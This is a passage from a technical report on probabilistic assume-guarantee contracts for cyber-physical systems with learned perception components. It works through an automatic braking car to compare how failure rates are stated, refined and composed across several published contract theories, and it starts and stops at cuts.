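The other inputs are unconstrained. A component satisfies the contract with level β if, with probability at least β, the random inputs take a history for which all the component's runs meet the saturated guarantee, whatever values the other inputs take. The level isn't part of the contract, so a manufacturer gives the supplier the contract with its distribution and separately asks for a level of, say, 90 percent.

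For the braking network, the colour of the car ahead and the angle of the sun could be random inputs, and the true gap could be unrestricted. A level of 0.98 then means that 98 percent of combinations of colour and sun angle, weighted by how often they occur, cause no bad estimate at any gap up to 100 m. This is stricter than a test score, because a white lorry that fools the network counts as a failure even if it does so only at 70 m.

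Delahaye and Caillaud saturate their contracts, so they measure the probability that the assumption implies the guarantee. The result depends on whether the inputs in the assumption are random. If the weather is random and clear in 10 percent of histories, the failing network from the example reaches a level of 0.95. If the weather is unrestricted, a history of the remaining inputs counts as a success only if the network would succeed in clear weather. The network would fail in clear weather for half of these histories, so the level is 0.5. A designer can therefore avoid the inflated figure by keeping the variables in the assumption out of the distribution.

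Delahaye and Caillaud also considered measuring the share of time for which the guarantee holds, the closest match to "right 98 percent of the time". They rejected it because these shares don't combine. A network and a controller that each work 98 percent of the time may fail at different moments, and the car needs both at once. Levels for whole histories do combine, and they can be multiplied if the two components have separate random inputs.

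### Random steps

In *Probabilistic Contracts for Component-based Design* (Gössler, Xu and Girault, 2010), the component itself makes random choices. The contract is a finite state machine. In some states the component exchanges signals with its surroundings. In others it takes a random transition, and the contract gives an interval of permitted probabilities for each possible transition. The component is a machine of the same kind, with exact probabilities instead of intervals.

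The special state ⊤ represents a broken assumption, and once a contract reaches it, the component may do anything. In another special state, ⊥, no component can satisfy the contract any longer.

In one example, a server receives a request. With a probability of at least 0.9 it must move to a state in which it answers, and with a probability of at most 0.1 it may move to a state in which it doesn't. In the second state, the contract assumes that no further request arrives. A server that reaches an answer by two routes, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2, and fails with probability 0.1 satisfies the contract. A program can check this by linear programming.

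The probabilities of the transitions leaving a state must sum to 1, so their intervals constrain each other. If a state has two outgoing transitions with the intervals [0.7, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.3], the first can never have a probability above 0.8, because the second always has a probability of at least 0.2.

Each interval bounds a conditional probability, the probability of taking a transition given that the run has reached the transition's starting state. The braking network's contract could have a state for "clear weather, gap below 40 m", with a transition to "good estimate" labeled [0.98, 1]. Foggy drives never reach that state, so they can't raise the probability. The network that fails in half of its clear runs takes this transition with a probability of about 0.5, so it breaks the contract.

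The machines have no memory beyond their current state, so under the contract just described, a bad estimate wouldn't make the next one more likely to be bad. The crosswalk calculation had the same weakness. A designer can correct this by adding a state for "the last estimate was bad", with a separate interval for the next estimate. Fog also needs its own state. If the contract treated fog as a broken assumption, the machine would enter ⊤ and never leave it, and the network would have no obligations for the rest of the drive, even after the fog lifted. An ordinary fog state avoids this if it has the interval [0, 1] on its transitions and a way back to clear weather. The gap has to be divided into ranges because the number of states is finite.

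### Random quantities in a single requirement

The stochastic contracts that Li and colleagues proposed in 2017 put the probability inside individual requirements. Each requirement is built from chance constraints of the form P{μ(v) ≤ 0} ≥ p, where v is a random quantity and μ a function of it. For the braking car, P{e − d − 3 ≤ 0} ≥ 0.98 requires a probability of at least 0.98 that the estimate e exceeds the true gap d by no more than 3 m. The constraint itself is either true or false. Engineers join such constraints into formulas with "and", "or", "not" and phrases like "always between time 0 and time 10", and write both the assumption and the guarantee as such formulas. The rules of the exact theory then apply unchanged. Li and colleagues stress that they don't use a probabilistic notion of satisfying a contract.

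Li and colleagues apply this to linear systems with random disturbances, in examples that include an aircraft's electric power supply. If a disturbance has a normal distribution, a chance constraint becomes an ordinary inequality. For example, if the network's error e − d were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the constraint above would hold exactly when 2.05σ ≤ 3, so σ could be at most 1.46 m. For other disturbances there may be no exact formula, and they use cautious approximations that an optimisation program can handle. For perception, it is hard to describe the errors at all. A network that overlooks the car ahead may return 100 m by default, and a normal distribution with a small σ would make such errors far rarer than they really are.

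Where "always" appears also matters. In these formulas it can appear only outside the probability, so "always, over ten moments, P ≥ 0.98" means that each moment on its own is good with probability at least 0.98. The probability that all ten are good can then be as low as 0.82 if the errors are independent and 0.80 if they are not, so a car that needs ten good estimates in a row needs a different requirement.

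"If A, then G" is an ordinary logical implication here, between two statements that are each true or false, so the theory uses neither reading. Whether the failing network passes depends on how the designer writes the contract. If the assumption is "the weather is clear with probability at least 0.9", it is false in a place where only 10 percent of runs are clear, so the contract requires nothing there and the network passes. If the assumption is a fixed fact, such as a starting gap between 40 and 100 m, the probability in the guarantee has to hold for every such starting gap, much as a conditional probability would. If the designer writes the whole implication inside the chance constraint, the result is 0.95 again.

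### Random runs

*Formally verifying decompositions of stochastic specifications* (Hampus and Nyberg, 2024) assigns probabilities to complete runs. A component is a function that takes a history of the inputs and returns a probability distribution over histories of the outputs, and a specification is a set of such functions. Hyperproperties are also sets of components rather than sets of runs, but their components do not assign probabilities to runs.

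A contract can be written as P≥p(A, G), where A and G are timed automata (state machines with clocks) that accept or reject runs. A component implements the contract if, for each input history that A accepts, its outputs satisfy G with probability at least p. This is stricter than requiring P(G | A) ≥ p, because P(G | A) averages over all runs in which A holds.

Their power supply example gives a way to measure the difference. The main supply fails within 6 hours with probability at most 0.3. If it fails at 3 hours or later, a backup must keep the power on for at least 2 more hours with probability at least 0.8. The whole system should deliver power for 7 hours. In the worst case, the main supply fails with probability 0.3 too early for the backup to last until hour 7, and otherwise fails just after 6 hours. In the second case, the backup lasts long enough with probability 0.8, so the system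 delivers power for 7 hours with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

If 0.8 were only an average, the backup could work every time after an early failure, when it is no use, and only 71 percent of the time after a late one. The system would then succeed with probability 0.5. Hampus and Nyberg's algorithm checks the average because it groups many histories together. It proved their requirement that the system succeed with a probability of more than 45 percent. Had they required 55 percent, it would have returned "unknown", although the contracts guarantee that level.

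To use this form for the braking network, the designer must first decide what counts as an input. If the images are the input, the network has no randomness. Its estimates for each history of images are either good or not, so the probability of success is 1 or 0, and requiring at least 0.98 for every history is the same as an exact guarantee. If the inputs are the weather and the true gap, paint, sunlight and everything else that alters the image become part of the component's randomness. The contract then requires a success probability of at least 0.98 for every history of clear weather and gaps up to 100 m. It doesn't specify how paint and sunlight vary, so someone must supply that distribution before the contract can be checked.

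The probability also applies to the whole drive. A network that gets 98 percent of images right could satisfy the contract if all its errors fell on 2 percent of drives, but if the errors were spread evenly, it would hardly ever complete an hour without an error.

The 2024 theory has two restrictions that matter for a car. Components have to form a chain without feedback, and variables can change only in jumps. A related paper by Hampus and Nyberg, *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, removes the second restriction. It allows variables that change continuously and describes them through yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a motor is above 200 °C. Its automata can run forever, but the algorithm for checking refinement always finishes.

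The same two researchers, Hampus and Nyberg, later published a more general theory, at a conference in 2024 and in a journal in 2026. *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts* starts from rules that hold for contracts with and without probabilities, then adds distributions over runs in continuous time. An engineer proves that the parts' contracts imply the system's contract by applying rules of inference rather than by searching through automata. Some of these rules establish that two quantities are statistically independent. The worked example is an automatic emergency brake, similar to the braking car in this report. Hampus and Nyberg list machine learning among the sources of randomness that contracts have to cover, along with hardware faults and "ghost objects", which a sensor reports although they aren't there.

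Applied to the network that fails in half of its clear runs, with clear weather in 10 percent of all runs, the four forms give different verdicts:

| Place of the probability | Form of the contract | Success rate of the failing network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | (A, G) with a distribution over random inputs; the component reaches a level β | 0.95 if the weather is a random input, 0.5 if it is unrestricted |
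| Transitions | State machine with an interval of probabilities on each random step | 0.5 |
| Single requirements | Formulas for A and G built from constraints P{…} ≥ p | Depends on where the designer writes "if the weather is clear" |
| Whole runs | P≥p(A, G), for every input history that A accepts | At most 0.5 |

### Contracts for systems with learned parts

Researchers have only recently begun to develop probabilistic contracts for learned components. Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues (2025) do so in *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*, with the goal of quantitative safety, meaning safety expressed in numbers.

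Nuzzo (2024), who also worked on the 2017 stochastic contracts, applies that line of work to AI-enabled driving. The sensing and planning parts have separate contracts, whose composition has to refine a safety requirement for the car. The sensing part has three sensors, each with a contract that limits its probability of failure to δ. The designer uses these contracts to derive a limit for the sensing part as a whole.

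## Refining and composing measured rates

In the exact theory, a carmaker can replace a component with any other whose contract refines the original's, and can calculate a system's contract from those of its parts. Both methods depend on inclusions between sets of runs. A guarantee may instead be a measured rate, such as "the estimates are good on 98.5 percent of drives", where a drive counts as good if every estimate on it is within the limit. Some of the exact rules still hold for such a rate, some need an additional number, and others no longer work.

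### Narrowing the environment

A guarantee that holds at a measured rate can be weakened safely, as in the exact theory. If a network's estimates are within 2 m of the true gap on 99 percent of drives, they are within 3 m on at least 99 percent, because every drive that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one.

Narrowing the environment is different. In the exact theory, a component that implements (A, G) also implements (A′, G) for any smaller assumption A′ ⊆ A, so a network that is accurate in all weather is accurate in rain. Suppose instead that engineers measured the braking network on a mix of drives. The weather was clear on 95 percent of them, and the estimates were good on 99.5 percent of those. It rained on the other 5 percent, and the estimates were good on 80 percent of those. The overall rate is

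0.95 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.98525.

Someone who drives only in rain has a narrower environment than the one in the test. For that driver, the same network fails to give a good estimate on 20 percent of drives, compared with 1.475 percent in the test.

*ScenicProver* has a refinement rule for rates that seems to avoid this problem. If a component satisfies C1 with probability at least p, and C1 refines C2, then the component satisfies C2 with probability at least p. This holds because "A2 implies G2" is true in every run where "A1 implies G1" is true, so it is at least as probable. But the rule requires the distribution of runs to stay the same, and its rates are probabilities of implications. If C2 assumes rain, all the clear drives count as successes, so the rate for C2 is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.99. That is higher than 0.98525, as the rule requires, but the success rate in rain is only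 0.80.

### Guarantees that hold in other weather

The simplest repair is to state a separate rate for each condition, here 99.5 percent in clear weather and 80 percent in rain. Anyone who knows how often it rains locally can then calculate the overall rate. If 60 percent of drives are in rain, the overall rate is 0.4 × 0.995 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.878. *ScenicProver* includes this weighted average in an operation called weak merge, which combines one rate for the runs that satisfy an assumption with another for the runs that do not.

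Measuring a separate rate for each condition requires more testing. Demonstrating a rate of 99 percent at 95 percent confidence takes about 300 drives without a failure. Five factors, such as weather, light and road type, with four values each, give 1,024 conditions, which would need more than 300,000 such drives. Each rate is still an average. The 80 percent in rain might consist of 95 percent in drizzle and 20 percent in downpours, with four drizzly drives for every downpour. The average would then again be too high for a driver in a region of downpours. Contracts built from field data, covered later, also state a separate guarantee for each situation.

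Hampus and Nyberg apply the strictest form of this repair, requiring the bound to hold for every history of inputs that meets the assumption. If the success probability is at least p for each history, it is at least p for any mixture of them, so narrowing the assumption is safe again. But nobody can measure such a bound directly, because a test seldom includes the same complete history twice.

Their algorithm checks refinement between such contracts by searching for a counterexample. In the power supply example, it sorts runs by whether each of four automata accepts them, which gives 16 classes. It rules out impossible classes, such as runs in which the main supply lasts six hours but not three. The unknowns are the probabilities of the remaining classes. Each component's contract becomes a linear inequality in these unknowns, and the algorithm adds the negation of the system's requirement.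 If the inequalities have no solution, components that satisfy their contracts cannot violate the requirement, so the refinement holds.

A second repair keeps a single success rate but guarantees it for a family of distributions. If a share r of drives is in rain, the braking network succeeds on 0.995 − 0.195r of all drives. For every r up to 0.2, this is at least 0.956, so the supplier can guarantee 95.6 percent to any customer for whom at most a fifth of drives are in rain. A wider family lowers the guarantee, and if r can be anything up to 1, it drops to 80 percent, the rate in the worst condition.

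*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) gives rules for composing guarantees of this kind. In one of its models, the probabilities of a component's steps are formulas containing unknown parameters, and a guarantee must hold for every parameter value in a given range. Another rule uses separate checks of the components to show that a system's success rate only rises, or only falls, as a parameter grows. An engineer can then test the guarantee at one end of the range.

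In their other model, the probabilities can change during a run. At each step, an imagined opponent called nature picks a distribution from a set of allowed ones. Mertens and colleagues found that the usual rules for composition do not carry over directly in three cases:

- **Sets with gaps.** Suppose the chance of rain is either 5 or 50 percent, and nature's choice depends on the state of another component. Averaged over those states, the chance may be 20 percent, which the first component's guarantee does not cover.
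- **Nature without memory.** Here nature must make the same choice whenever the whole system returns to the same state. One component can be in the same state while the other is in a different one, so nature's choices may still vary from that component's point of view.
- **Multiplied intervals.** Let two components each succeed with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A common shortcut multiplies the ends of the intervals and gives each of the four joint outcomes a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. It therefore permits the probabilities 0.34 and 0.34 for the two outcomes in which the first component succeeds, and 0.16 for each of the others. The first component would then succeed with probability 0.68, which is outside its own interval.

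The rules do hold if the sets have no gaps, nature can remember the past, and the composition avoids the shortcut.

A third repair limits how far the conditions of use may differ from those of the test. Let p(x) be the frequency of situation x in testing, q(x) its frequency in use, and f(x) the probability that the network fails in it. Suppose that no situation is more than k times as frequent in use as in testing, so that q(x) ≤ k·p(x) for every x. The failure rate in use is then

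Σ q(x)f(x) ≤ k · Σ p(x)f(x),

or at most k times the failure rate in the test. For someone who drives only in rain, k = 1/0.05 = 20, so the bound is 20 × 1.475 = 29.5 percent, compared with a true rate of 20 percent. The extra 9.5 points come from the clear-weather failures, which made up 0.475 percent of the test drives. The bound multiplies them by 20 too, although this driver has no clear drives at all.

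In contract terms, narrowing an assumption to a share s of the tested runs multiplies the failure rate by at most 1/s. The bound is tighter for small changes. If rain becomes twice as common, k is 2 and the bound is 2.95 percent, while the true rate is 2.45 percent. Engineers can use the bound without knowing which situations cause the failures, but they need a value of k that covers every situation. If the car meets snow that the test never included, no finite k exists. The situations must also be specific enough for the failure rate f(x) to be the same in testing and in use, so "rain" is too coarse if downpours cause more failures than drizzle.

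### Refinement with a level

Delahaye and Caillaud also define a refinement that holds only with a certain probability. In their example, a company orders two subsystems from different suppliers. The complete system must never have its output y on while its input a is off. The engineers know of three possible faults, but the contracts assume that the third never occurs. The suppliers' components meet their contracts with levels α and β. Because the two contracts have separate, independent random inputs, the components together meet the composed contract with level α × β.

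Then the engineers learn that the third fault can occur, so they need a contract without that assumption. They calculate the level γ with which the old contract refines the new one, which is the probability that the new guarantee holds given that the old one does. This way, they don't have to divide the system again and write new contracts for the suppliers. The delivered system meets the new contract with level α × β × γ, which is 0.984 for levels of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999.

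By the theorem, if a component meets C1 with level β and C1 refines C2 with level γ, the component meets C2 with level β × γ. The random inputs that the contracts share must have the same distribution in both. Moving from mixed weather to rain alone is therefore not a refinement in this theory.

Whether the product βγ is correct depends on how engineers obtain γ. Let C1 be the braking network's contract for drives without rain, and C2 the same contract for all weather. The network breaks C1 on 0.475 percent of all drives, so β = 0.99525. If engineers calculate γ from the network's own results, it is 0.98525/0.99525, and the product is exactly the overall rate of 0.98525.

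A carmaker that has only the contracts cannot do this, because C1 requires nothing in rain and the network might fail on every rainy drive. C1 then ensures C2 only on the 95 percent of drives without rain. With γ = 0.95, the product is 0.94549, but such a network succeeds on only 0.95 × 0.995 = 0.94525 of drives. The product is slightly too high because multiplying treats some drives as both rainy and clear-weather failures, which is impossible. The safe rule is to subtract both shortfalls from 1, which gives a level of β + γ − 1, here exactly 0.94525.

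The 2008 theory left out availability, the share of time a system works. *Probabilistic Contracts*, a 2011 journal paper, covers both availability and reliability, and it reduces checking satisfaction and refinement to standard verification problems.

### Composing parts that must all work

The same addition gives a rule for composition. In saturated form, the composed contract holds in every run in which both parts keep their own contracts. If the parts keep them with probabilities of at least p1 and p2, they break them in at most 1 − p1 and 1 − p2 of runs. The share of runs with at least one broken contract cannot exceed the sum of these, so both contracts hold with probability at least

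1 − (1 − p1) − (1 − p2) = p1 + p2 − 1.

Two parts with success rates p1 = 0.99 and p2 = 0.995 both succeed with probability at least p1 + p2 − 1 = 0.985. If their failures are independent, the probability is the product, 0.98505. The difference, (1 − p1)(1 − p2), is the share of runs in which both parts fail, which adding the failure rates counts twice. Here it is one run in 20,000, so engineers lose almost nothing by not assuming independence.

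*ScenicProver* uses this rule for composition, conjunction and strong merging. In its braking example, simulations showed that the perception system keeps its contract in at least 92.55 percent of runs, and the developers assumed at least 99 percent for the brakes. The car therefore keeps its distance in at least 91.55 percent of runs. Multiplying the two rates would give 91.62 percent.

Each of the two figures also has a confidence of 99.9 percent, and *ScenicProver* multiplies these confidences to get 99.8 percent for the result. This assumes that the evidence for the two figures is independent. Drawing separate samples satisfies this assumption, but engineers cannot ensure that a camera and a brake fail independently.

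The guaranteed rate falls quickly as parts are added to a chain. For 20 parts with a rate of 0.99 each, the sum rule gives 0.80, and the product, which assumes independent parts, gives 0.82. For 100 such parts, the sum rule gives 0 and so guarantees nothing, while independent parts would all work in 37 percent of runs. The sum rule also requires all the rates to refer to the same distribution of runs. If the network's rate comes from city streets and the brakes' rate from a wet test track, the sum of their failure rates doesn't apply to either place.

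If one part depends on another, an engineer can write a rate into the assumption itself. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a message that passes from a sender through a channel to a receiver:

- The sender suffers a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
- If the probability of a broadcast is at least 0.8, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7.

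Each statement discharges the assumption of the next, as in the exact theory, and the system's guarantee is 0.7 without further arithmetic because the statements about the parts already include it. Suppose the receiver misses 10 percent of all messages. In the worst case, the channel broadcast every message that the receiver missed, which leaves 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. The receiver's statement has to hold for every channel that reaches 0.8, whichever messages that channel loses, so a test with one channel cannot establish it.

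### Redundant parts

Designers often add a second sensor so that a car still works when one sensor fails. If each sensor fails on 1 percent of drives, the share of drives on which both fail can be anything from 0 to 1 percent. It is 0 if one sensor fails only in tunnels, the other fails only in open country, and no drive includes both, but it rises to 1 percent if both are cameras that fail only when the windscreen they share is dirty. Multiplying the two rates, which gives 0.01 percent, is correct only if the failures are independent.

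Two sensors can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose 2 percent of drives are in fog, and each sensor fails on half of the foggy drives and never otherwise. Each sensor then fails on 1 percent of all drives. Even if the failures are independent of each other within the fog, both sensors fail on a quarter of the foggy drives, or 0.5 percent of all drives. That is 50 times the 0.01 percent expected if the failures were independent across all drives.

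Some designs use three sensors and take the median, the middle value. The car in the *ScenicProver* study does this with a radar, a laser and a camera. The median can be wrong only if at least two of the three sensors are wrong. If each sensor fails on 1 percent of drives, the three rates add up to 3 percent, and each drive with a wrong median involves at least two failures, so the median is wrong on at most 3/2 = 1.5 percent of drives. In the worst case, the median is therefore less reliable than a single sensor. The direction of the errors also matters. In the study's simulation, a failing radar returns too high a distance and a failing laser too low a distance, so if both fail, the median is the camera's estimate.

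The table compares system failure rates when each part fails in 1 percent of runs.

| Arrangement | If failures are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, and the system needs both | 1.99% | 2% |
| Two sensors, and the system needs either | 0.01% | 1% |
| Three sensors, and the system takes the median | at most 0.03% | 1.5% |

Whether failures are independent hardly matters when the system needs every part, but it changes the result by a factor of 100 for two redundant sensors. The individual sensors' contracts contain no information about joint failures, so engineers have to test the sensors together, which takes far more driving. Showing at 95 percent confidence that the sensors fail together on at most 0.01 percent of drives takes about 30,000 drives without a joint failure, compared with 300 failure-free drives to show a 1 percent limit for one sensor.

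Sometimes the dependence is part of the design. In the power supply that Hampus and Nyberg describe, the backup works only after the main supply has charged it. In one version, the main supply fails at random at an average rate of once in 20 hours, and the backup takes over with probability 0.85, but only if it has charged for two hours. The main supply fails within six hours in 25.9 percent of runs. The power goes off in 12 percent of runs, because in more than a third of these failures the backup has not yet charged. Assuming that the backup fails independently 15 percent of the time would give only 3.9 percent. An engineer can see from the charging assumption in the backup's contract when the backup offers no protection, which a single failure rate would hide.

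### Retraining one of two networks

In many systems, one network reads the output of another. Suppose the braking car has a second network that reads the stream of estimated gaps and predicts whether the car ahead is about to stop. Its developers tested it on estimates from the first version of the perception network, and its predictions were right on 99.5 percent of drives. The supplier then retrains the perception network, and the new version keeps its estimates within 2 m on more drives than the old one.

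In the exact theory, this would be a refinement, and nobody would have to check the second network again. With rates, the developers lose their evidence for the second network, because 99.5 percent was an average over the old version's estimates. Suppose the old estimates jittered around the true gap, and the second network learned to smooth them out. The new estimates may err less often but be steadily 1.5 m too low for seconds at a time. Both versions stay within 2 m, but a rate measured with jittering errors does not show what happens with steady ones. The bound on the frequency ratio does not help either, because the new network may produce sequences of estimates that the old one never produced, and then no finite k exists.

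Delahaye and Caillaud's definition of composition rules out this mistake because a contract may not treat an input as random, with a fixed distribution, if another component controls that input. To compose the two contracts anyway, engineers remove the input from the list of random ones and add a wrapper, a small component that passes on either a random value or the other component's output. The second network's level then has to hold for any estimates the network receives, and the 99.5 percent from the old test does not establish that.

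One advantage of *ScenicProver* is that engineers need to retest or reverify only the components that have changed, but this holds in general only for components with proofs. The braking controller in its example has a proof that covers every possible estimate, so the proof still holds when the perception network is replaced. A measured rate depends on the distribution of runs, which depends on all the components together. After the perception network changes, the old rate for another, unchanged network describes runs that the new system may no longer produce.

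The developers can measure the second network again without new drives if they kept the camera images. They can run the images through the new perception network, pass its estimates to the second network and count the second network's errors. The new count is valid as long as the predictions do not affect how the car drives. If they do, the car would have braked at other moments, and the camera would have recorded different images.

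## When the controller shapes what the network sees

The braking car is a closed loop. Each of the network's estimates changes the brake command, the command changes the gap, and the gap determines what the camera records next. Contracts are harder to combine in a closed loop because the network's guarantee and the controller's guarantee may each depend on the other. The images engineers collect to test the network also depend on which controller was driving at the time.

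### Circular reasoning

Suppose two components control the signals x and y under these contracts:

- The first component guarantees x = 0, assuming y = 0.
- The second component guarantees y = 0, assuming x = 0.

If x = y = 1, both assumptions fail, so both components satisfy their contracts. Using each guarantee to discharge the other component's assumption therefore doesn't prove that both signals are 0.

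The exact composition formula avoids this error. For these two contracts it returns the assumption "x = 0 or y = 0", which excludes the case x = y = 1. But both signals are internal, so nobody outside the system can make it true. The error arises only when an engineer drops the assumption and treats "x = 0" and "y = 0" as unconditional.

The same circularity can arise in the braking car. Suppose the network is accurate only at gaps of at least 5 m, because a closer car fills the whole image, and the controller keeps the gap above 5 m as long as the estimates are within 3 m. If the gap is 2 m and the estimate is 60 m throughout a drive, neither component breaks its contract. But this drive cannot happen if the car starts 60 m behind the car ahead. The network can fail only after the gap has fallen below 5 m, and the controller lets that happen only after the network has failed. A sound proof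 has to use the order of these events.

### Induction over time

The remedy is to divide time into steps and let each guarantee rely only on what the other component has already delivered:

- The first component guarantees x = 0 at step 0 without any assumption. At each later step, it guarantees x = 0 if y was 0 at every earlier step.
- The second component guarantees y = 0 at each step if x has been 0 up to and including that step.

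Now x is 0 at step 0, so y is 0 at step 0, so x is 0 at step 1, and by induction both signals are always 0. If both signals are always 1, the first component breaks its contract at step 0. One delay in the loop is enough, and the second component still responds to x within the same step. Abadi and Lamport's requirement that a guarantee stay true one step longer than its assumption has the same effect.

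In the car, the delay comes from the vehicle's motion. The estimate at step k depends on the gap at step k, and the brake command depends on that estimate, but the command can change the gap only from step k + 1 onwards.

Physical quantities change continuously, so strictly speaking there is no next step. Let x start at 0 and grow at the rate √w, where w is an input. This component guarantees that x stays at 0 as long as w = 0. If we connect the output x to the input w, x can stay at 0, but it can also follow x = t²/4, which grows at the rate t/2 = √x. In the second case, the assumption and the guarantee fail together, immediately after t = 0.

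*Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) therefore distinguishes two ways of satisfying a contract. Under weak satisfaction, the guarantee holds for as long as the assumption does, which is enough for components in a chain. A loop needs strong satisfaction, in which the guarantee outlasts the assumption. The paper also gives conditions under which weak satisfaction implies strong satisfaction. If the guarantee outlasts the assumption by a fixed time δ, induction works again, and the proof in *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) proceeds in intervals of that length.

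### Contracts with a built-in delay

*Contract composition for dynamical control systems* (Sharf, Besselink and Johansson, 2024) builds the delay into the contracts. At step k, the assumption restricts a component's current input, and the restriction may depend on inputs and outputs up to step k − 1. Engineers can therefore describe surroundings that react to the component. For example, they can assume that a human driver in the next lane will not change lanes while the automated car is alongside but may do so at other times.

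The guarantee restricts the output at step k and may refer to earlier signals and the current input. If it does not depend on an input's current value, the connection carrying that input has a delay. Sharf and colleagues require at least one delayed connection in every loop.

Without a delay, the guarantees can contradict each other. In one example, the first component receives d and u and guarantees y(k) = d(k) + u(k) + 1, while the second receives y and guarantees u(k) = y(k) + 1. Together, these equations require d(k) = −2. But the first contract assumes that d lies between −1 and 1, so the two guarantees can't both hold for any allowed d.

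With a delay, the loop unrolls into an infinite sequence y(0), u(0), y(1), u(1), …, in which each value depends only on earlier ones. By induction along this sequence, if each component satisfies its own contract, the components together satisfy the composed contract.

Sharf and colleagues apply this to a column of cars in a single lane, with time steps of one second. Each follower must stay at least 2 seconds behind the car in front and drive at no more than 100 km/h. Its controller must limit the acceleration command u to

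u ≤ (gap − 2v)/2 + (v_front − v)/2 − 0.3,

where v and v_front are the two cars' speeds in m/s, and the 0.3 m/s² covers wind and friction. If both cars drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 46 m, u can be at most 2.7 m/s². One second later the follower's speed is at most 20 + 2.7 + 0.3 = 23 m/s, at which a 2-second distance is 46 m. The gap is still 46 m, because both cars covered 20 m in that second. So if the distance is sufficient at one step and the controller obeys the limit, the distance is also sufficient at the next step.

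Their algorithm checks such a system by solving one linear program per component and one more for the system's guarantee. For 100 cars, with 198 components, this took just under five minutes on a laptop. They also simulated two controllers that satisfy the same contract. Both kept the 2-second distance for 300 seconds, although the car in front repeatedly braked hard.

The vehicle's contract is demanding because it does not limit how hard the car in front can brake. If that car stopped instantly, a follower 2 seconds behind at 100 km/h would have to brake at about 14 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The controller also receives exact positions and speeds. If a network estimated them from camera images instead, the controller's contract would need an assumption about those estimates, and the network's contract would need one about the gaps between the cars.

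Pacti would reject that pair of contracts because each one's assumptions restrict a signal the other component produces, so combining them could repeat the error in the x and y example. Pacti's variables have no built-in order in time, but a designer can add one by using separate variables for each step. In one case study by Incer and colleagues, five robots cross a grid without colliding. The contracts relate each robot's position at one step to its position at the next. Pacti computes the safe moves, the program selects one, and the calculation repeats.

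### Computing where the system can go

Perception contracts raise the same difficulty. The network must conform to the map M in every state the system reaches, but those states depend on the network's estimates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their theorem seem circular.

The circle disappears if engineers compute the reachable states with M in the network's place:

1. They choose a generous range of states, such as all gaps from 5 to 100 m, and check that the network conforms to M there.
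2. Starting from the permitted initial states, they compute every state the system could reach at the next step if perception returned any estimate that M allows.
3. They repeat the calculation for each later step, and check that all the computed states are safe and lie inside the chosen range.

The real system starts inside the computed set. If it is inside at step k, it is also inside the range where the network conforms, so M allows the real estimate. The next real state is then among those computed for step k + 1. Nobody has to know the real system's reachable states in advance, and the first range can be very crude.

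Miao and colleagues avoid the step-by-step calculation by stating the contract over an invariant set R. The network must conform in every state in R, and any allowed estimate in those states must lead to a next state in R. A system that starts in R therefore never leaves it. For the braking car, no controller can keep the gap below 100 m, because the car ahead can drive away. The 100 m limit therefore remains an assumption about other drivers, while the controller must enforce the 5 m limit.

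If M allows large errors, the computed reachable set may become too large to prove anything. Varying the error bound with the state can keep it smaller. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) did this for mountain car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The reachable sets were much smaller than with bounds that vary with time.

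Engineers still have to check that the network conforms everywhere in the range, including states the system rarely visits, and a single violation interrupts the induction, so the proof no longer applies after it. The 30 simulated landings by Li and colleagues produced about 30,000 estimates, of which about 410 lay outside M, an average of 14 per landing. Nevertheless, only one landing left the computed set, and all 30 met the requirement. This suggests that occasional bad estimates do little harm.

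### Test images from another controller

Suppose engineers tested the braking network on images from a car whose controller kept gaps of 30 to 80 m. The carmaker then installs a controller that follows at 12 m. The test included no images taken at that distance, so the measured success rate is weak evidence of how the network will perform with the new controller, and the frequency-ratio bound does not apply.

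The controller is now partly responsible for keeping the network's inputs similar to the test images, just as the warehouse robot's controller had to respect the turning limit that perception imposed. If the network's contract assumes gaps of 30 to 80 m, the designer can see that the new controller violates that assumption. A contract that lists only clear weather would not reveal this.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish a change of controller from a change in deployment conditions. A new controller changes how often the system visits each state, but not the probability of each estimate in a given state. They therefore measure the error rates separately for each state, which makes the rates independent of the controller that collected the data. A change in deployment conditions, such as new weather, can still alter the rates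 within each state.

This works only if engineers have enough images of each state, including states the old controller rarely visited. The state must also include everything the controller influences that affects the image. For example, a controller that brakes harder tilts the camera further towards the road, so an error rate measured for each gap alone may not hold for the new controller.

Scarbro and Mangal use their confidence intervals in a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions. The shield tracks which true states are consistent with the estimates so far, and permits an action only if it is likely enough to be safe for every error rate within the intervals. In four simulated tasks, including aircraft taxiing, their shields made the system safer than existing methods did. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest models.

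Small changes to a controller can also move the system away from its test conditions. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) analyses what happens when a trained network replaces the controller that collected its training data. If a stable baseline controller keeps correcting deviations, the resulting shift remains bounded but is generally not zero. Suppose deviations shrink to 90 percent of their size at each step, while the network's errors add 0.1 m per step. The deviation then settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 m, ten times the error added at each step.

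Other road users respond to the controller as well. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) consider a car that has to avoid a pedestrian. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. For instance, an engineer records the largest prediction error on each of 99 drives and takes the 95th smallest. With a probability of at least 95 percent, the largest error on a further drive will not exceed this value, but only if that drive comes from the same distribution as the others. But the car uses the bound as a safety radius around the pedestrian, so changing the bound changes how the car drives, and the pedestrian reacts to that.

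Their method therefore changes the radius gradually:

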